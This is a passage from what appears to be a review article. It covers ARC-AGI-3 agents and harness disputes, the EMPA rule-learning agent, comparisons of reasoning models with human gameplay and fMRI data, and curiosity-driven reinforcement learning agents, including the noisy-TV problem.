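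*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which reached 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics processor with no internet access. Each agent tests its guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and can read them after the earlier record has dropped out of the model's context. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever the agents learned about a game had to be stored in those files or the model's current context.

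### Whether the harness belongs to the agent

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. Constantin (2026) objected in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter used for that result when its reasoning was set to "none". This was 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. Constantin also criticised the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

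ARC Prize had good reasons to be strict about harnesses. People can build their own knowledge of a game into a harness, as the foundation demonstrated by releasing one that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves, much like the key-and-door script. The official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games for this reason. The foundation also argued that a future general AI would not need "task-specific external handholding".

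Help that works in one game may also fail in another. A team at Duke University, with access to only three of the public games, built a harness that lets a model search its own history with Python code. When the foundation tried it on the others, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0 on bp35. Few people finished bp35 either, but at least ten of the 14 who tried it completed six or more levels.

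*ARC-AGI-3* treats this result as evidence that engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress. But the tr87 score also suggests that a model from before the benchmark's launch could work out an unfamiliar game once it had a good way to consult its past moves. The harness's builders had not seen that game, so they couldn't have written its rules into the software.

By July, other teams had harnesses that brought existing models close to 100 per cent on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Their 99 per cent is somewhat inflated, because they reran games that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result. Retrodict, an agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community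 Leaderboard*, uses a similar check. Its guesses about the rules must account for the recorded history before it can take another action. It scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $654.

OpenAI's complaint in July was about more general software. The two memory settings that had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score contained nothing about the games. OpenAI noted that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82, but Sol finished all six levels with these settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they were available to all customers.

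This is a sensible boundary for a claim about discovering rules. People remember why they made a move, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has an additional memory problem. Astra's scores on the standard harness fit this explanation. It scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning set to "none" but only 17.5 per cent at "low". Perhaps without hidden reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into its visible replies, and so had more to refer back to.

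Constantin's headline is therefore too strong. The adapter preserves what the model has worked out but contains no information about the games, so the model had to work out the rules itself. The standard harness is still useful for testing whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize holds a future general AI should be able to do. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

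### Astra's notes and its economy of moves

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In s5i5, a game with a rotating hub and parts that change length, one of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note matched each control to the coordinates of its button. In the game wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, its position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise.

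These notes are better evidence of how the model plays than an explanation it might write afterwards, because on the standard harness, a model in a long game has to rely on its notes for anything that happened early on. But much of the process is still missing from the notes, and ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run its own code. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

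Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Counting only moves favours the model, which can consider many possible moves before making one. The testers had limited time and earned five dollars for each game they finished, with no bonus for saving moves. For them, pressing a key to see what happened was often easier than thinking it through. But they played about nine games per session, so they could get used to the format. Astra's run at 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

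### Rule discovery and its limits

Memorised solutions can't plausibly explain high scores on dozens of unpublished games. Blind trial and error would take far more actions than Astra used, and the games contain no keys or doors that a model could recognise from its training text. The best explanation is that the strongest models work out the rules by acting and then use them to plan, which is good evidence against the claim that language models succeed at games only by repeating what they have memorised.

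A model might still have practised on similar games. The foundation worries that developers could generate large numbers of lookalikes for training, as it believes happened with its static puzzles. A model trained on them would still have to find the rules of each new game, but it would know what sort of rules to expect. Scores alone can't rule this out. However, the success of Claude Opus 4.6 on tr87 suggests that models had some of the ability these games require before the public games were available to copy.

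Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't show that an agent can cope with any unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this after Astra's results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. They share a screen format and a small set of controls. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

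The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra's notes "extraordinarily vindicating". But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Since then, models from Google and Anthropic have also passed 97 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. But the new scores come from the same benchmark, so they can't show how well the ability carries over to other settings.

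The benchmark provides even less evidence that agents set their own goals. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests and describes the agent as choosing a target partly from its "own intrinsic drive". Yet the prompt in the same paper begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent has to find out what counts as winning, which can be difficult, but the experimenters tell it to win.

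The scores also don't show that the models learn as people do. People see coloured shapes, whereas a model typically receives the grid as numbers, and Astra's notes are full of exact coordinates that few people would keep in their heads. Astra's efficiency is another reason for doubt, because a player that explored as people do should need about as many moves as they do, not half as many. A closer comparison would need to follow what each player tries, move by move. This would be possible with the recordings ARC Prize has published of all 342 human attempts at the public games.

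## People and machines learning the same games: behaviour and brain activity

Two players can finish a game with the same score even if one touched a deadly object twice before avoiding it and the other touched it hundreds of times. A full record of learning, including mistakes, detours and repeated attempts, can distinguish between explanations of learning that predict the same final score. Researchers have also begun to compare models' internal activity with brain scans of people playing the same games.

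The easiest difference to see between people and machines is how fast they learn. People play Atari games competently after a few minutes or a handful of attempts, whereas standard deep reinforcement learning agents need tens or hundreds of hours of play. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built an agent that starts with some of the knowledge people bring to a game, and tested whether it learned as fast as people do and in the same way.

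### EMPA, an agent that works out the rules

Their agent, EMPA ("Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent"), receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. It assumes that every game has three sets of rules, which cover how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game in a win or a loss. A complete set of these rules is called a theory, and a game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible theories.

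EMPA ranks theories by Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a theory, $s$ is everything that has happened on the screen, and $a$ is the agent's sequence of actions. All theories start equally probable, so their ranking depends on how well each one predicts what happened. When objects collide, a theory's likelihood is multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$ if it accounts for the result and by $\varepsilon$, a small number, if it doesn't. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, a single collision would favour the right rule over a wrong one by 99 to 1. EMPA can learn from one touch because it assumes that the same kind of contact always has the same effect.

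The key-and-door game, with plain coloured blocks in place of the pictures, shows how this works. EMPA first waits for 15 steps and watches what moves by itself. It then looks for pairs of object types that it has never seen touch, and makes each such contact a goal. Suppose it walks to the green block (the door), which stops it. It then touches the orange block (the key), which disappears and is added to what it is carrying. Because what it carries has changed, EMPA treats every contact between itself and another object as untested again, and it returns to the green block. This time the block disappears and EMPA wins the level. EMPA then adds a condition to its rule, that the green block disappears only when the player touching it is carrying an orange block.

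On the next level, EMPA can plan by using its best theory as a simulator and searching through possible futures, up to 1,000 at first and more if it keeps failing. The only real reward comes at the end of the level, so the planner adds smaller ones for partial progress and for getting closer to a useful object. It discards simulated situations that contain nothing new. If its own position or that of a nearby danger differs from the prediction, it plans again.

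Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Everyone saw uniform coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. They scored how efficiently each player learned a game:

$$\kappa = \frac{c^2}{n\,t}$$

Here $c$ is the number of levels the player completed, $n$ is the number of levels in the game, and $t$ is the number of steps the player took. A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. A player who completes only two of them in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,560 times less. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

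People and EMPA also played alike. Both took short, direct paths to particular objects, first to find out what the objects did and later to use them. Both touched deadly objects only a handful of times, whereas DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times. Most of DDQN's contacts were with neutral objects such as walls, because a player that moves at random keeps bumping into them. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with occasional random moves, EMPA failed about as often as DDQN.

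EMPA also differed from people in that it sometimes kept exploring after it had found a way to win, because it lacked the information that games almost always have just one. It never overlooked a useful action, as people sometimes did.

This similarity covers what the players touched and when, so it is much better evidence of a human-like process than a matching score would be. But the designers built much of it in. EMPA represents its theories in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the language the games were written in. Its designers also specified which block it controls and which blocks are walls, and it could compute for up to 24 hours per game. Tsividis and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit the agent's possible theories less closely. EMPA therefore shows that learning rules, exploring on purpose and planning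 are together enough to learn games of this kind as fast as people do. It doesn't show that people learn them in the same way, or that no other method would be enough.

### Reasoning models on the same games

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their thinking before they answer, don't have EMPA's framework of possible rules built in. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) compared eight of these models, five from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek, with 32 people who had learned games of this type inside a brain scanner. The paper counts 12 games because two groups of participants each played six, but five were the same for both groups, so there were seven different games.

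Each game had nine levels, and later levels added new rules. People saw coloured squares and had 60 seconds per level, after which the next level began whether or not they had won. The models received the same information as text, including each object's colour and position. They could reread their own earlier reasoning, and they were given a general description of how grid games work and some hints about discovering rules. A model had to win a level twice in a row before moving on.

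The written reasoning shows real investigation. In one run of *Zelda*, a key-and-door game with monsters, DeepSeek V3.2 had to work out which object it controlled. It pressed "up", saw the dark blue object move up, and concluded that it controlled that one. Later it died on touching a gold object and wrote that "GOLD" might have been treasure, even though the colour name had been chosen to hide what the object was.

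To compare the pace of discovery, Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player needed to win a level for the first time. They then measured how far each agent's distribution of first-win times was from people's. The measure, called the earth mover's distance, works as if one lined up both sets of times from fastest to slowest and averaged the gaps between their logarithms:

$$d = \int_0^1 \left| \log Q_{\text{agent}}(u) - \log Q_{\text{people}}(u) \right| du$$

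$Q(u)$ is the number of steps by which a fraction $u$ of the first wins had occurred. The measure uses logarithms, so it depends on ratios, and the difference between 100 and 200 steps counts the same as the difference between 10 and 20. If the logarithms are natural, which fits the step counts in the paper's appendix, a distance of 0.28 means that matched times differ by a factor of about 1.3, and a distance of 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

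| Player | Distance from people, first win | Median steps for each later win | Levels won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 32 | 75 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11 to 65 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 64 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 | 28 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 | – |

EfficientZero is a deep reinforcement learning agent that learns to predict the game and plans with its predictions. Its distance from people includes the practice levels it needed first. DeepSeek V4-Pro was closest to people, at a distance of 0.28.

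The first column makes the models look more human-like than they are, because only levels that a player won have a first-win time. A model that wins a few easy levels quickly and fails everywhere else can look very human on this measure. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12 of its 108 levels, yet its distance from people was smaller than EMPA's. DeepSeek V4-Flash won the second-largest share of levels, 59 per cent, and had the least human-like timing of all eight. The human distribution also leaves out wins that would have taken someone more than a minute. EMPA's 0.49 may make it look more human-like than it is, since an appendix table for "EMPA 2.0" gives a typical first win of 312 steps, averaged over games, compared with 73 for people.

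The solve rates aren't quite comparable either. People got a turn at every level, while a model stuck on level three never reached level four, and the main figures count the unreached levels as failures. The appendix gives much higher rates for the models, up to 87 per cent, apparently because it leaves those levels out. On the other hand, people had only a minute per level. The safest reading is that when these models discovered how to win, they usually needed about as many steps as people did, but most of the models failed to discover it more often than people did.

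The models relied heavily on reasoning. When Botos and colleagues switched it off and left only past screens and actions in the record, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 65 to 18 per cent of levels, and the largest Qwen model's fell from 55 to 19 per cent.

### Winning the same level again

Someone who understands a level should win it faster the second time. People did, taking a median of 32 steps for each later win. The reasoning models needed between 45 and 88 steps, although they had matched people's pace on first wins.

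Botos and colleagues attribute most of this to models repeating their first winning route exactly. On a key-and-door level, a player may first walk to the door, find it locked, fetch the key and walk back. On the second attempt, some models went to the locked door again before fetching the key, even when they had mentioned the shorter route in their written reasoning. Some smaller models also repeated old moves when the other characters were in different places. The models behaved much like the script in the key-and-door example, except that they had found the route themselves.

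A success rate does not show this difference, because the roundabout route still wins. It is less clear what the difference shows about understanding. The models could state the rule and plan a better route, so they had more than a record of past moves. But they did not reliably use what they knew when they could copy a sequence of moves that had already worked from earlier in the conversation.

Replaying became rarer as the Qwen models got larger, and it was almost absent in the three DeepSeek models. Yet none of these models had a median below 45 steps, so something else must have slowed the DeepSeek models. The 60-second limit may also explain part of the gap, because a person could win a level twice only if both wins fitted into the minute, which favours short levels. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since EMPA and EfficientZero had no such limit and needed 34 and 40 steps.

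An agent that repeats its wins quickly has not necessarily learned the way people do. EfficientZero took a median of 40 steps for later wins, almost as few as people and closer to them than any of the reasoning models. But it had learned far more slowly than people, and on first wins alone it was the least human-like player.

### Predicting brain scans from a model's activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which follows the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of several seconds. In these recordings, the scanner measured each small cube of brain tissue (voxel) every two seconds. A brain-encoding study tests how well a model's internal activity predicts those measurements.

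Botos and colleagues showed a model each screen that a participant had seen, as text, and recorded the activity in one layer of the network just before the model would have begun to write. They then fitted a separate prediction for each voxel:

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{k=2}^{5} w_{v,k} \cdot x(t-k)$$

Here $x(t-k)$ is the model's activity for what the person saw $k$ scans earlier, and the weights $w_{v,k}$ set how much each feature of that activity contributes to the prediction for voxel $v$. The researchers fitted the weights on two-thirds of the levels and predicted the scans for the rest. The score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The prediction also included terms for button presses, the game and level, and the time, so that their effects would not be attributed to the model. This analysis covered 21 of the 32 people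 and seven of the eight models.

In the visual areas of the brain, the strongest models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best of the other agents, EfficientZero, stayed below 0.015. Elsewhere the absolute gap was smaller, but the models' correlations were still roughly ten times as high. The trained models' correlations were also 6.4 to 6.9 times higher than those of networks with the same design and random weights. Scrambling the order of the model's activity within a level or a game lowered the match with brain activity, so the match depended on what was happening from moment to moment.

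A model reading text can predict activity in visual cortex because the text lists where every coloured object is, and visual cortex responds to coloured objects in those places. The random networks received the same text, so having the information in the input isn't enough for a good prediction. Training on language evidently puts that information into a form from which a simple weighted sum can recover what the brain is responding to.

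Botos and colleagues then tested what the match depended on. Telling the model the true rules of the game or halving its history of past screens made little difference, and cutting the history to a tenth lowered the match only modestly. If the match had come from what a player had learned about the rules, both kinds of change should have mattered. They concluded that they had measured how similarly the model and the brain represent the current state of the game, and that the measurement did not cover learning or planning.

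The set-up makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because the models wrote no reasoning while they were being compared with brain activity. In the nearest equivalent test of play, with reasoning off, they won only 13 to 31 per cent of levels. The same models therefore showed a human-like pace of discovery in one condition and a match with brain activity in another, so the brain data provide no direct evidence about the condition in which they played well.

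### What other scanning studies found

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) used DQN in the same way in an earlier study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations*. Six people each played *Pong*, *Enduro* and *Space Invaders* in a brain scanner for four and a half hours. DQN's activity predicted brain activity along a pathway from the visual areas to the parietal cortex, which helps to guide movement. In five of the six participants, it predicted better than the raw pixels, a network that only compressed the images, or a DQN trained on one of the other games. Training on the particular game therefore added predictive information that a general description of the image lacked.

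To identify what DQN represented in *Pong*, Cross and colleagues labelled the positions of the ball and both paddles in each frame, along with the ball's velocity. The arrangement of activity in DQN's last two hidden layers correlated with the arrangement of those labels at about 0.54, compared with only 0.06 for the raw pixels. Brain activity was also related to the labels.

The match with brain activity doesn't mean that DQN and the participants played alike. In the study's supplement, DQN's average *Pong* score is 17.2, while the six participants' averages are between −3.1 and 1.5. The match also could not have exposed the shortcut of reading the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, because an agent using it would represent that paddle, and so does the brain of a person watching the ball.

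A larger dataset on *Super Mario Bros.* shows that much of the match between a network and brain activity can come from the picture alone. *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* (2025) used about 15 hours of scans from each of five players. According to its published reviews, a network with random weights already explained about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in brain activity, and training a network to play or to imitate the players added only one or two percentage points. One reviewer described the random network as essentially random projections of the pixels and concluded that low-level vision was a major source of the match.

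A model's ability to play the game seems to matter little at this scale. In an earlier report on three networks, Paugam (2024) found that one trained only to classify photographs predicted players' brain activity better overall than one trained to play *Mario*. In the 2025 results, the network trained to play did slightly better. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, also included the game console's memory as a predictor, which holds the full state of the game but isn't supposed to think like a player.

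All the networks in the 2025 study predicted brain activity poorly on held-out levels. The title attributes this to training from scratch, but the random network also predicted poorly on those levels, so the reviewers suspected that the regression or the choice of levels was the cause. One reviewer also pointed out that the players were probably still learning in the scanner, whereas the networks' weights were fixed.

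Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, studied the same 32 people as *Reason to Play*, but gave their models pictures of the screen. Averaged over the whole cortex, a vision-language model with instructions reached a correlation of 0.047, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for DDQN. The comparison puts EMPA at a disadvantage because they reduced it to eight numbers per scan. However, the vision-language model without instructions still did better than EMPA (0.021) when they reduced its activity to eight numbers too.

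Instructions helped here. The vision-language model reached only 0.029 with an empty prompt, and asking it to analyse the scene or choose a move produced the largest gains in frontal, parietal and movement-planning areas. This does not necessarily contradict Botos and colleagues, because even their shortest prompt told the model which actions it could take. A model told that it has a move to choose may represent the screen differently from one that is only shown pictures, whatever else it is told about the rules.

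Oota and colleagues also tested whether a Qwen 3.5 model's activity during written reasoning matched brain activity. The correlation was 0.012 at the last token of the reasoning, 0.031 at the final answer, and 0.036 when they averaged over the whole stretch of reasoning. The result varied threefold depending on where they read the network's activity, which is a reason not to rely much on any single figure.

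Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), who collected the scans of the 32 people, came closest to studying learning itself. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, they looked for the moments when EMPA would revise its theory of the game. They found signs of these revisions in prefrontal and visual areas. They also found signs of the theory itself in prefrontal cortex, and these grew briefly stronger when a revision happened. This is a more demanding test than predicting activity from the current screen, because a revision depends on what the player believed before.

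But the study has weaknesses. Botos and colleagues found seven errors in the code of the DDQN agent it compared with EMPA, one of which restricted random exploration to two of the six actions. They also note that the study had no comparison with random networks. When they compared EMPA with their own corrected DDQN, EMPA's theories still predicted activity better in 19 of 23 brain regions, but all the correlations were below 0.01.

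### From a correlation to a shared way of thinking

An early version of *Reason to Play* was titled *From Interaction to Abstraction*, and its subtitle included the claim that reasoning models "Learn Games Like Humans". The later title refers only to "alignment", though the abstract still calls the models compelling accounts of human learning and decision making. The behavioural results give some support to that description, but according to the paper's own analysis, the brain results concern something else.

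The effects are also small. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in a voxel's activity. A low figure is partly to be expected, because fMRI is noisy and much of the variation has nothing to do with the game. Researchers usually show people the same thing repeatedly and use the consistency of their responses to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could get. This is hard to do with a game, because no two people see the same thing for long. On the first level of one puzzle game, 14 of 21 players had made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step. Without a ceiling, nobody can say whether 0.10 is most of what there is to predict or a small part of it. Botos and colleagues point out that studies of people listening to stories report correlations of similar size, so the result is normal for the field, but the comparison doesn't show how much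 of the predictable activity the model captures.

Among the reasoning models, those that played better did not predict brain activity better, which counts against the idea that the match came from a shared way of playing. DeepSeek V3.2 and V4-Flash won the most levels, but both predicted brain activity worse than the Qwen models did. The best predictor was a mid-sized Qwen model. Botos and colleagues do report that agents with more human-like first-win times tend to predict brain activity better. But a model can do well on that measure with 12 wins out of 108, and a trend across so few models could easily reflect some other difference between them.

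The reasoning models are also far larger than DDQN and EfficientZero, have a different design, learned from text instead of play, and received the game in a different form. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes the same problem in vision research, where most studies compared existing networks that differed in training goal, design and data at once. Its solution was to train a series of networks that varied these factors systematically, which would be hard to do with a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

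The models' training data raise a further doubt about the behaviour. The games are variants of well-known ones, and researchers have published their rules. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control for what the models had read. A model that had met descriptions of such games would have fewer possible rules to test, so its first wins would come sooner. People have also played games before, so some of this knowledge is common to both and does not make the comparison unfair. The hints in the prompt are a stronger objection, because they told the models how to go about discovering rules.

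Guest and Martin's warning about inferring a shared mechanism from a correlation also applies here. Many systems that encode where things are on a screen will predict the brain activity of someone looking at that screen. A person and a model could both represent the key's position but decide what to do about it in entirely different ways. A claim that they think alike is about how they make those decisions, which is Marr's algorithmic level.

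Botos and colleagues suggest experiments that would address the question more directly. Models would have to play actively, using memory and reasoning, while staying in step with what a particular person did. They also observe that none of the games contradicts a rule the player has already learned. If a safe colour suddenly became deadly, a person would probably die once or twice and then revise the rule. A model that relies on its past wins might keep walking into blocks of that colour, and researchers could use the scans to check whether its activity at that moment resembles the brain activity of a person revising the rule.

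## Curiosity-driven agents and what makes people explore

EMPA tries things out because its designers made every untested contact a goal. The curiosity-based agent that Dubey and colleagues used was simpler, and explored because it gave itself an intrinsic reward whenever it failed to predict the result of an action. Curious agents play many games well without receiving the score, but this does not show that they explore for the same reasons as people.

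### A reward for surprise

A curious agent has an extra network that predicts the result of each action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the screen at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the next screen. The reward is larger when the network assigned those features a lower probability. In practice, the researchers used the squared difference between the predicted and actual features as the reward.

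Suppose that the only two features in the key-and-door game are the figure's column and a number that is 1 while the key is on the screen and 0 once it has gone. The figure steps from column 4 onto the key in column 5. Nothing has vanished before, so the network predicts (5, 1), but the key disappears and the actual features are (5, 0). The reward is (5 − 5)² + (1 − 0)² = 1. After a few more games the network predicts (5, 0.1), and picking up the key earns only 0.01. The agent now gains more by going somewhere it can't yet predict, such as the door.

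How well a curiosity-driven agent does depends on which features of the screen it predicts. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details caused most of the prediction error. Burda and colleagues had more success with random features, which come from a network with fixed random weights. They also used inverse dynamics features, which come from a network trained to identify the agent's action from two successive screens. Those features mostly describe things the agent can affect.

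### Playing well without the score

The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robots and two mazes. The agents received no game reward and no signal that a game had ended. The researchers used the score only to measure how well the agents played.

The agent scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features and in 70 per cent with random features. (The appendix gives 71 and 67 per cent, respectively, for most of the training period.) Beating random play is a weak test, but some scores were comparable to those of agents trained to maximize the score. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

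In *Breakout*, for example, the player gets points when the ball hits a brick and the brick disappears. Each missing brick leaves a pattern that the agent has seen less often, so the next bounce is harder to predict and earns more intrinsic reward. To keep seeing new patterns, the agent has to keep returning the ball. If it loses its last life, the full wall comes back, which it has seen many times and can predict easily. The agent therefore learns to stay alive and break bricks, scoring points as a by-product.

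Burda and colleagues suggest that such results may reflect the skill of game designers, who lay out games to lead players onward. Designers reward progress with new rooms, enemies and music, so an agent that seeks the unpredictable will tend to make progress too. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing a game's layout. Their simulated robots also provide some evidence that curiosity can be useful where no designer has laid out a path, since one learned something like walking and another learned to keep hitting two balls.

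The agent can also play without pursuing the game's goal. In *Pong*, its games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the emulator started cycling through background colours and stopped responding. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues say this happens when the score has little to do with exploration, or when the agent explores inefficiently.

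Different intrinsic rewards suit different games. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Mega-Reward*, tested seven intrinsic rewards on 18 Atari games, with the displayed score covered so that agents couldn't learn from it. Their own reward, for gaining control over parts of the screen, did best in 13 games. In *Demon Attack*, agents using it scored 10,294 points, compared with 69 for a surprise reward like Burda's. But in *Kung-Fu Master* they scored 352, compared with 3,042 for surprise.

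Song and colleagues also point out a problem with judging such agents by their scores. If a game's scoring were reversed, so that every point gained became a point lost, an agent that never sees the score would play exactly as before. If it used to score 100 where random play scored 20, it would now score −100 where random play scores −20. It would have gone from better than random to worse without any change in its curiosity or skill.

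A curious agent's good score may measure how well the game rewards curiosity. The agent has still learned real skills, such as returning a ball, but we can learn little from the score about whether its curiosity resembles a person's.

### How the end of a game gives away the goal

Training software normally signals when a game is over, and the agent learns to expect no further reward. This signal can reveal the goal even if the agent never receives the score. Burda and colleagues note that an agent rewarded with one point for every step it stays alive can get a high score in *Breakout*, because surviving requires it to return the ball. If each step's reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, surviving forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, while dying after ten steps is worth about 9.6.

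The squared prediction error has a similar effect because it is never negative. An agent that receives it as a reward, together with the end-of-game signal, gains something from every extra step, even if little on the screen is new. Burda and colleagues removed the signal for this reason, and say that researchers who had earlier trained agents without game rewards overlooked the issue. With the signal removed, death was just another change of screen, but the agents still tended to avoid it because it returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

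Removing the signal doesn't remove the designer's influence, because the designer made death lead back to a familiar screen. Song's control-seeking agent failed in games that instead end with a few seconds of flashing. The flashing looked like control over the entire screen, so the agent could earn more reward by killing itself. People may sometimes lose on purpose for a related reason. In *What Makes Things Fun to Learn?*, Malone (1980) warned designers of educational games that a catastrophe, such as the hanging in *Hangman*, might be so interesting that players would give wrong answers to see it.

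### A television in the maze

A surprise-seeking agent can also get stuck on something it can never learn to predict. Suppose the second feature in the worked example describes a television that shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so watching earns 0.25 at every step, no matter how long the agent has watched. That is 25 times what the agent earns for picking up a familiar key.

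Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained only on this reward never found it, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious agents then learned far more slowly, though with enough training they sometimes still learned to reach the goal. The researchers had not seen this problem in the games.

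People can be distracted in a similar way. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people moved through a network of images by choosing one of three disks below each image. One choice led into a set of 50 images where most moves were random. Participants knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize five times. In practice, each participant could reach only one prize, and its value differed between participants.

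Many of the 57 people in the analysis kept returning to the random images after they had found the prize. Those whose prize was worth 2 francs returned most, and they didn't search any less in later rounds. Confusion about the layout is unlikely to be the main reason, since 30 of the 57 could reconstruct the whole path to the prize afterwards. Seeking novelty would explain the continued interest in the random images, which an agent that seeks information would eventually have lost. A novelty-seeking model that the researchers fitted to the data reproduced the main patterns of behaviour.

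Novelty and surprise do not always occur together. *Novelty is not surprise* explains that a person who seeks novelty prefers places they have seldom visited, even if they know exactly how to get there. The study also found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise did.

So both agents and people get distracted by randomness. But people explored the random images more when they could still hope for a bigger prize, and nothing in the surprise reward corresponds to this hope.

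### Entropy, information gain and empowerment

Researchers who compare people's exploration with that of agents mostly use three measures. Entropy measures how widely a player spreads their time over different situations, or states:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s) \log p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. A player who stays in one state has an entropy of 0, and one who divides their time equally between four states has an entropy of 2 bits.

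Information gain measures how much a player learns about the environment. One simple version gives a player $\log(1+N)$ units of information for trying the same action in the same state $N$ times. The first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10, so repetition soon adds very little.

Empowerment measures how much control a player has over what happens next:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

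Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information $I(A; S')$ between a player's action $A$ and the next state $S'$, meaning how much one reveals about the other, when the player can choose each action with any probability. If each of four keys reliably leads to a different place, empowerment is 2 bits. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where empowerment is low because the agent can't control where it ends up. A television that changes at random also provides no empowerment, despite its high entropy.

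### Do curious agents see what people see?

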